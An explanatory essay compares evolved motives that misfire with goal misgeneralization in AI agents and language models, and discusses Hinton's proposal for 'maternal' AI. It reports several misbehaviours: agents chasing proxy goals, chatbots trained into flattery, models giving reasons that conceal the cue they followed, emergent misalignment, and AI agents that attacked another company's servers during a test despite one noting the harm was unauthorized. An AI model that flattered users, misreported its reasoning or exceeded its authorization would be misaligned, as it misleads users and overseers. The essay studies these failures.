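Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still went to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

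An agent can also hit the coin by accident, which makes the failure look smaller than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To identify a wrong goal from behaviour, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, which need not be the intended one, or it is following a fixed rule, such as a memorised series of moves. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

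p(path | some goal) > p(path | fixed rule)

In a test on a small grid, an agent that went to where the goal used to be had a calculated 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. Simple arithmetic suggests how so few levels can matter. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in 55% of these levels. It then misses the coin in 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of all levels and, at 10 points per coin, loses an average of 0.09 points per level. Training can act on that small disadvantage, whereas ignoring the coin has no disadvantage when the coin is always at the end.

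Varied training didn't always work so easily. In a maze, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right-hand corner during training kept heading there when the cheese was somewhere else. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line, and the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Nobody could have learned this from the training mazes, because the target there was always both yellow and a line. For the same reason, watching people with crying babies can't show whether faces or cries matter more to them.

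Different parts of one agent can also respond to different cues. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its actions and another that estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The part that estimated reward had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to keep moving right. The duck that rescues a strange duckling and then kills it shows a similar split.

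### What corresponds to what

| Evolved motive | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|
| Ancestral environment | Levels with the coin at the end |
| Effects on reproduction | Points for reaching the coin |
| Cue that used to be reliable | The right-hand end of the level |
| Actual domain | Every right-hand end, with or without a coin |
| New environment | Levels with the coin somewhere else |

In this mapping, an end wall without a coin is a false positive, and a coin the agent runs past is a false negative.

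This case has the same ambiguity as the frog and the speck. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that sought either one would have earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. If we treat training as a kind of selection, we can still say what running right was for. Running right earned reward only because the coin was there, so the proper domain includes coins but not bare walls.

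Selection history determines a proper domain, which can differ from the goal the designers intended. The two match in CoinRun, but suppose a company wants a chatbot to help people and trains it on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to flattery. Training then strengthens flattery because it earns good ratings. Given that history, the tendency to flatter is for pleasing the people who rate the chatbot, so flattering them is not a misfire, even though the company wanted something else.

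Shah and colleagues distinguish the designers' wishes, the blueprint they actually train with, and the system's behaviour. The reward is badly specified if the blueprint doesn't match the wishes, and the goal has misgeneralized if the behaviour doesn't match the blueprint. Evolution has counterparts of the blueprint and the behaviour but not of the wishes. Nobody intended humans to have as many descendants as possible, so a couple who use contraception aren't going against any designer's wishes.

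Goal misgeneralization also requires a situation unlike those in training. Its closest biological counterpart is therefore an evolutionary trap, such as male beetles trying to mate with beer bottles, rather than a bird feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest.

### Goals and traits in language models

Language models can pick up an unintended goal from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of unknowns and then worked out expressions such as j + o − 6. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When Gopher then had to work out 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was, as if its goal included asking at least one question.

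*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in training was option A, so a model could do equally well by working out the answer or by always choosing A. The trained models chose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of question not in the training data.

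Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal which cue it is using. In an earlier experiment that the same paper cites, the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was A. The models' accuracy fell by up to 36%, and they justified choosing A without mentioning the pattern. In another experiment, Young (2026) gave models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where models followed a hint, they acknowledged it in their preliminary reasoning but not in their answer.

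Training can also spread a trait far beyond the examples that taught it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its flaws.

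Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, even when training changes only a very small set of added parameters. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as a case of models generalizing in unintended ways. But the CoinRun agent learned from a correct reward, whereas these models learned from bad examples and generalized from them surprisingly broadly.

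*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers. The usual scores also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, so some of the apparent change in goals could be lost competence, as with the agent whose view was upside down. The paper therefore tests eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, compares each result with the effect of training on similar but harmless data, and reports capability separately.

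Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. However, they could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. A model's earlier learning seems to influence where a new trait will spread.

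### The argument from evolution

Some researchers treat human evolution as evidence about what advanced AI will want. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Selection favoured whatever increased reproduction, but it produced people who plan and strive for other things. Training might similarly produce an AI system that plans to achieve its own goal, which merely correlated with high scores during training.

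Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning for winter, because selection could produce an urge to hoard more easily than an understanding of winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. In humans, a sweet taste stood in for nutrition, and nutrition stood in for reproductive success. Once people were clever enough to make their own food, they could make food that tasted better than anything in nature but was bad for them.

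Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training has the same weakness, because it keeps whatever most easily improves the score. They suggest this is how chatbots acquired an urge to flatter users, which can do serious harm when a user is at risk of psychosis. A superintelligent AI would have far more options than it had in training, and they expect it to use them to pursue something strange, causing human extinction as a side effect.

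In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent's own growing skill created the new situation. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

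Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be useful. Selection changes genes, and each brain then learns for itself, whereas AI training adjusts the network directly. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection only slightly changes how common each gene is.

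Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than like one agent that trained in one environment and then acted in another, because people today learn from modern surroundings from birth. Someone who loves ice cream has eaten it and enjoyed it, whereas the CoinRun agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level during training.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI means AI with general, human-level abilities), Steven Byrnes also rejects the comparison. Byrnes instead compares evolution to the programmers, the genome to the code they write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained system. But Byrnes still expects it to be very difficult to give a system the intended goals, whichever comparison is right.

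Pope's objection fits some misfires better than others. People's love for their pets grows over years of contact, so it is partly learned in the modern environment. But newly hatched turtles that crawl toward road lights have had no chance to learn about roads. Selection shaped their response in one environment, and the response fails in another without any retraining. It is much simpler, though, than the goals people worry about in AI.

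Learning within a lifetime can also go wrong in the way the CoinRun agent did. Someone who grew up hungry may keep finishing every plate long after food has become plentiful. The same brain learned in one environment and now acts in another, so the comparison doesn't depend on evolution. But many learned goals carry over well to new environments. A person who grew up loving dogs will usually still treat them kindly after moving abroad or becoming rich.

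If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we should expect more capable systems to depart from their intended goals in unpredicted ways, even after designers have fixed the known failures. Pope expects alignment methods to mostly keep working as systems improve, in which case failures should usually have identifiable causes in the training, such as a coin that was always in the same place. If Byrnes is right, changing either the reward or what a system learns from should change its goals.

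The experiments so far don't settle the matter. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal despite a correct reward, but training on a few more varied levels greatly reduced the problem. Emergent misalignment came as a surprise, yet Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where it would appear. A better test would train a series of increasingly capable models on ambiguous tasks, with both sides recording beforehand which goal they expect each model to adopt. If the predictions became less accurate as the models became more capable, this would favour Yudkowsky and Soares.

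### Could AI have maternal instincts?

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed deliberately giving AI an evolved motive, maternal instincts. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* (Shibu, 2025) reports the speech. Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain more control, so people won't be able to keep it in check by force. According to Fortune, the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. In his proposal, AI would be the mother and people would be the babies.

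BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* covers another talk, in which Hinton added that only such caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. In October 2026, ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* contrasted the motherly AI with a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners.

In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that a few basic wants keep control over a much larger brain, which gives some reason to think that a built-in motive could control a very intelligent system. He also separates knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere inside, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's servers during a security test. One wrote that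 they should not do unauthorized harm, but carried on when another urged it to.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt the common belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand people's suffering and so inevitably care about it. Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on this belief, since designers would have to put the caring in. But Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody who rushes to build superintelligence will manage to put love into it reliably.

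The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her concern has some basis in how parents behave. Babies can get their mothers out of bed, but mothers also hold screaming toddlers still for vaccinations. If AI cared for adults in the same way, it might overrule them whenever it thought it knew better.

A maternal AI would also need some way to recognize its "children". Byrnes discusses a similar problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which considers giving AI something like human sympathy. An AI that failed to recognize people could be as indifferent to them as people are to bacteria, while one that sympathized with the wrong things could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks humans recognize one another through innate responses to faces, ways of walking,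 speech and touch, although culture affects borderline cases such as bees.

Many AI systems interact with people mainly through text, so a plausible cue for helping would be a message that sounds like a person in need, but other chatbots can produce such messages. If nine in ten pleas for help online came from chatbots, an AI that answered them all equally would spend 90% of its effort on chatbots. It would also miss anyone who couldn't write, including babies. Using faces and voices as cues would not solve the problem, because computers can generate both and could make them more appealing than any real person's.

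Helplessness would also be a risky cue because an AI with a strong urge to look after the helpless might keep people dependent, or create helpless beings of its own to care for. People have done something similar by breeding dogs with infant-like faces. Human mothers usually want their children to grow up, and Hinton's proposal includes wanting people to realise their potential, so designers would have to build in that desire too.

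Designers could instead give the AI a register of living people, so that it recognized individuals as a ewe recognizes her lamb. The AI would then not look after a chatbot that messaged it, but someone would have to add every newborn to the register, and anyone missing from it would get no care. An AI that looked after whoever was logged in would be more like a mother rat, which usually accepts any pup in her nest.

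Unlike selection, designers can test these cues before relying on them. If the people in training always had accounts and typed their requests, an AI could learn to care about account holders rather than people, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level. Designers could check by giving the AI a choice between a silent person in danger and a program typing a desperate plea from a registered account.
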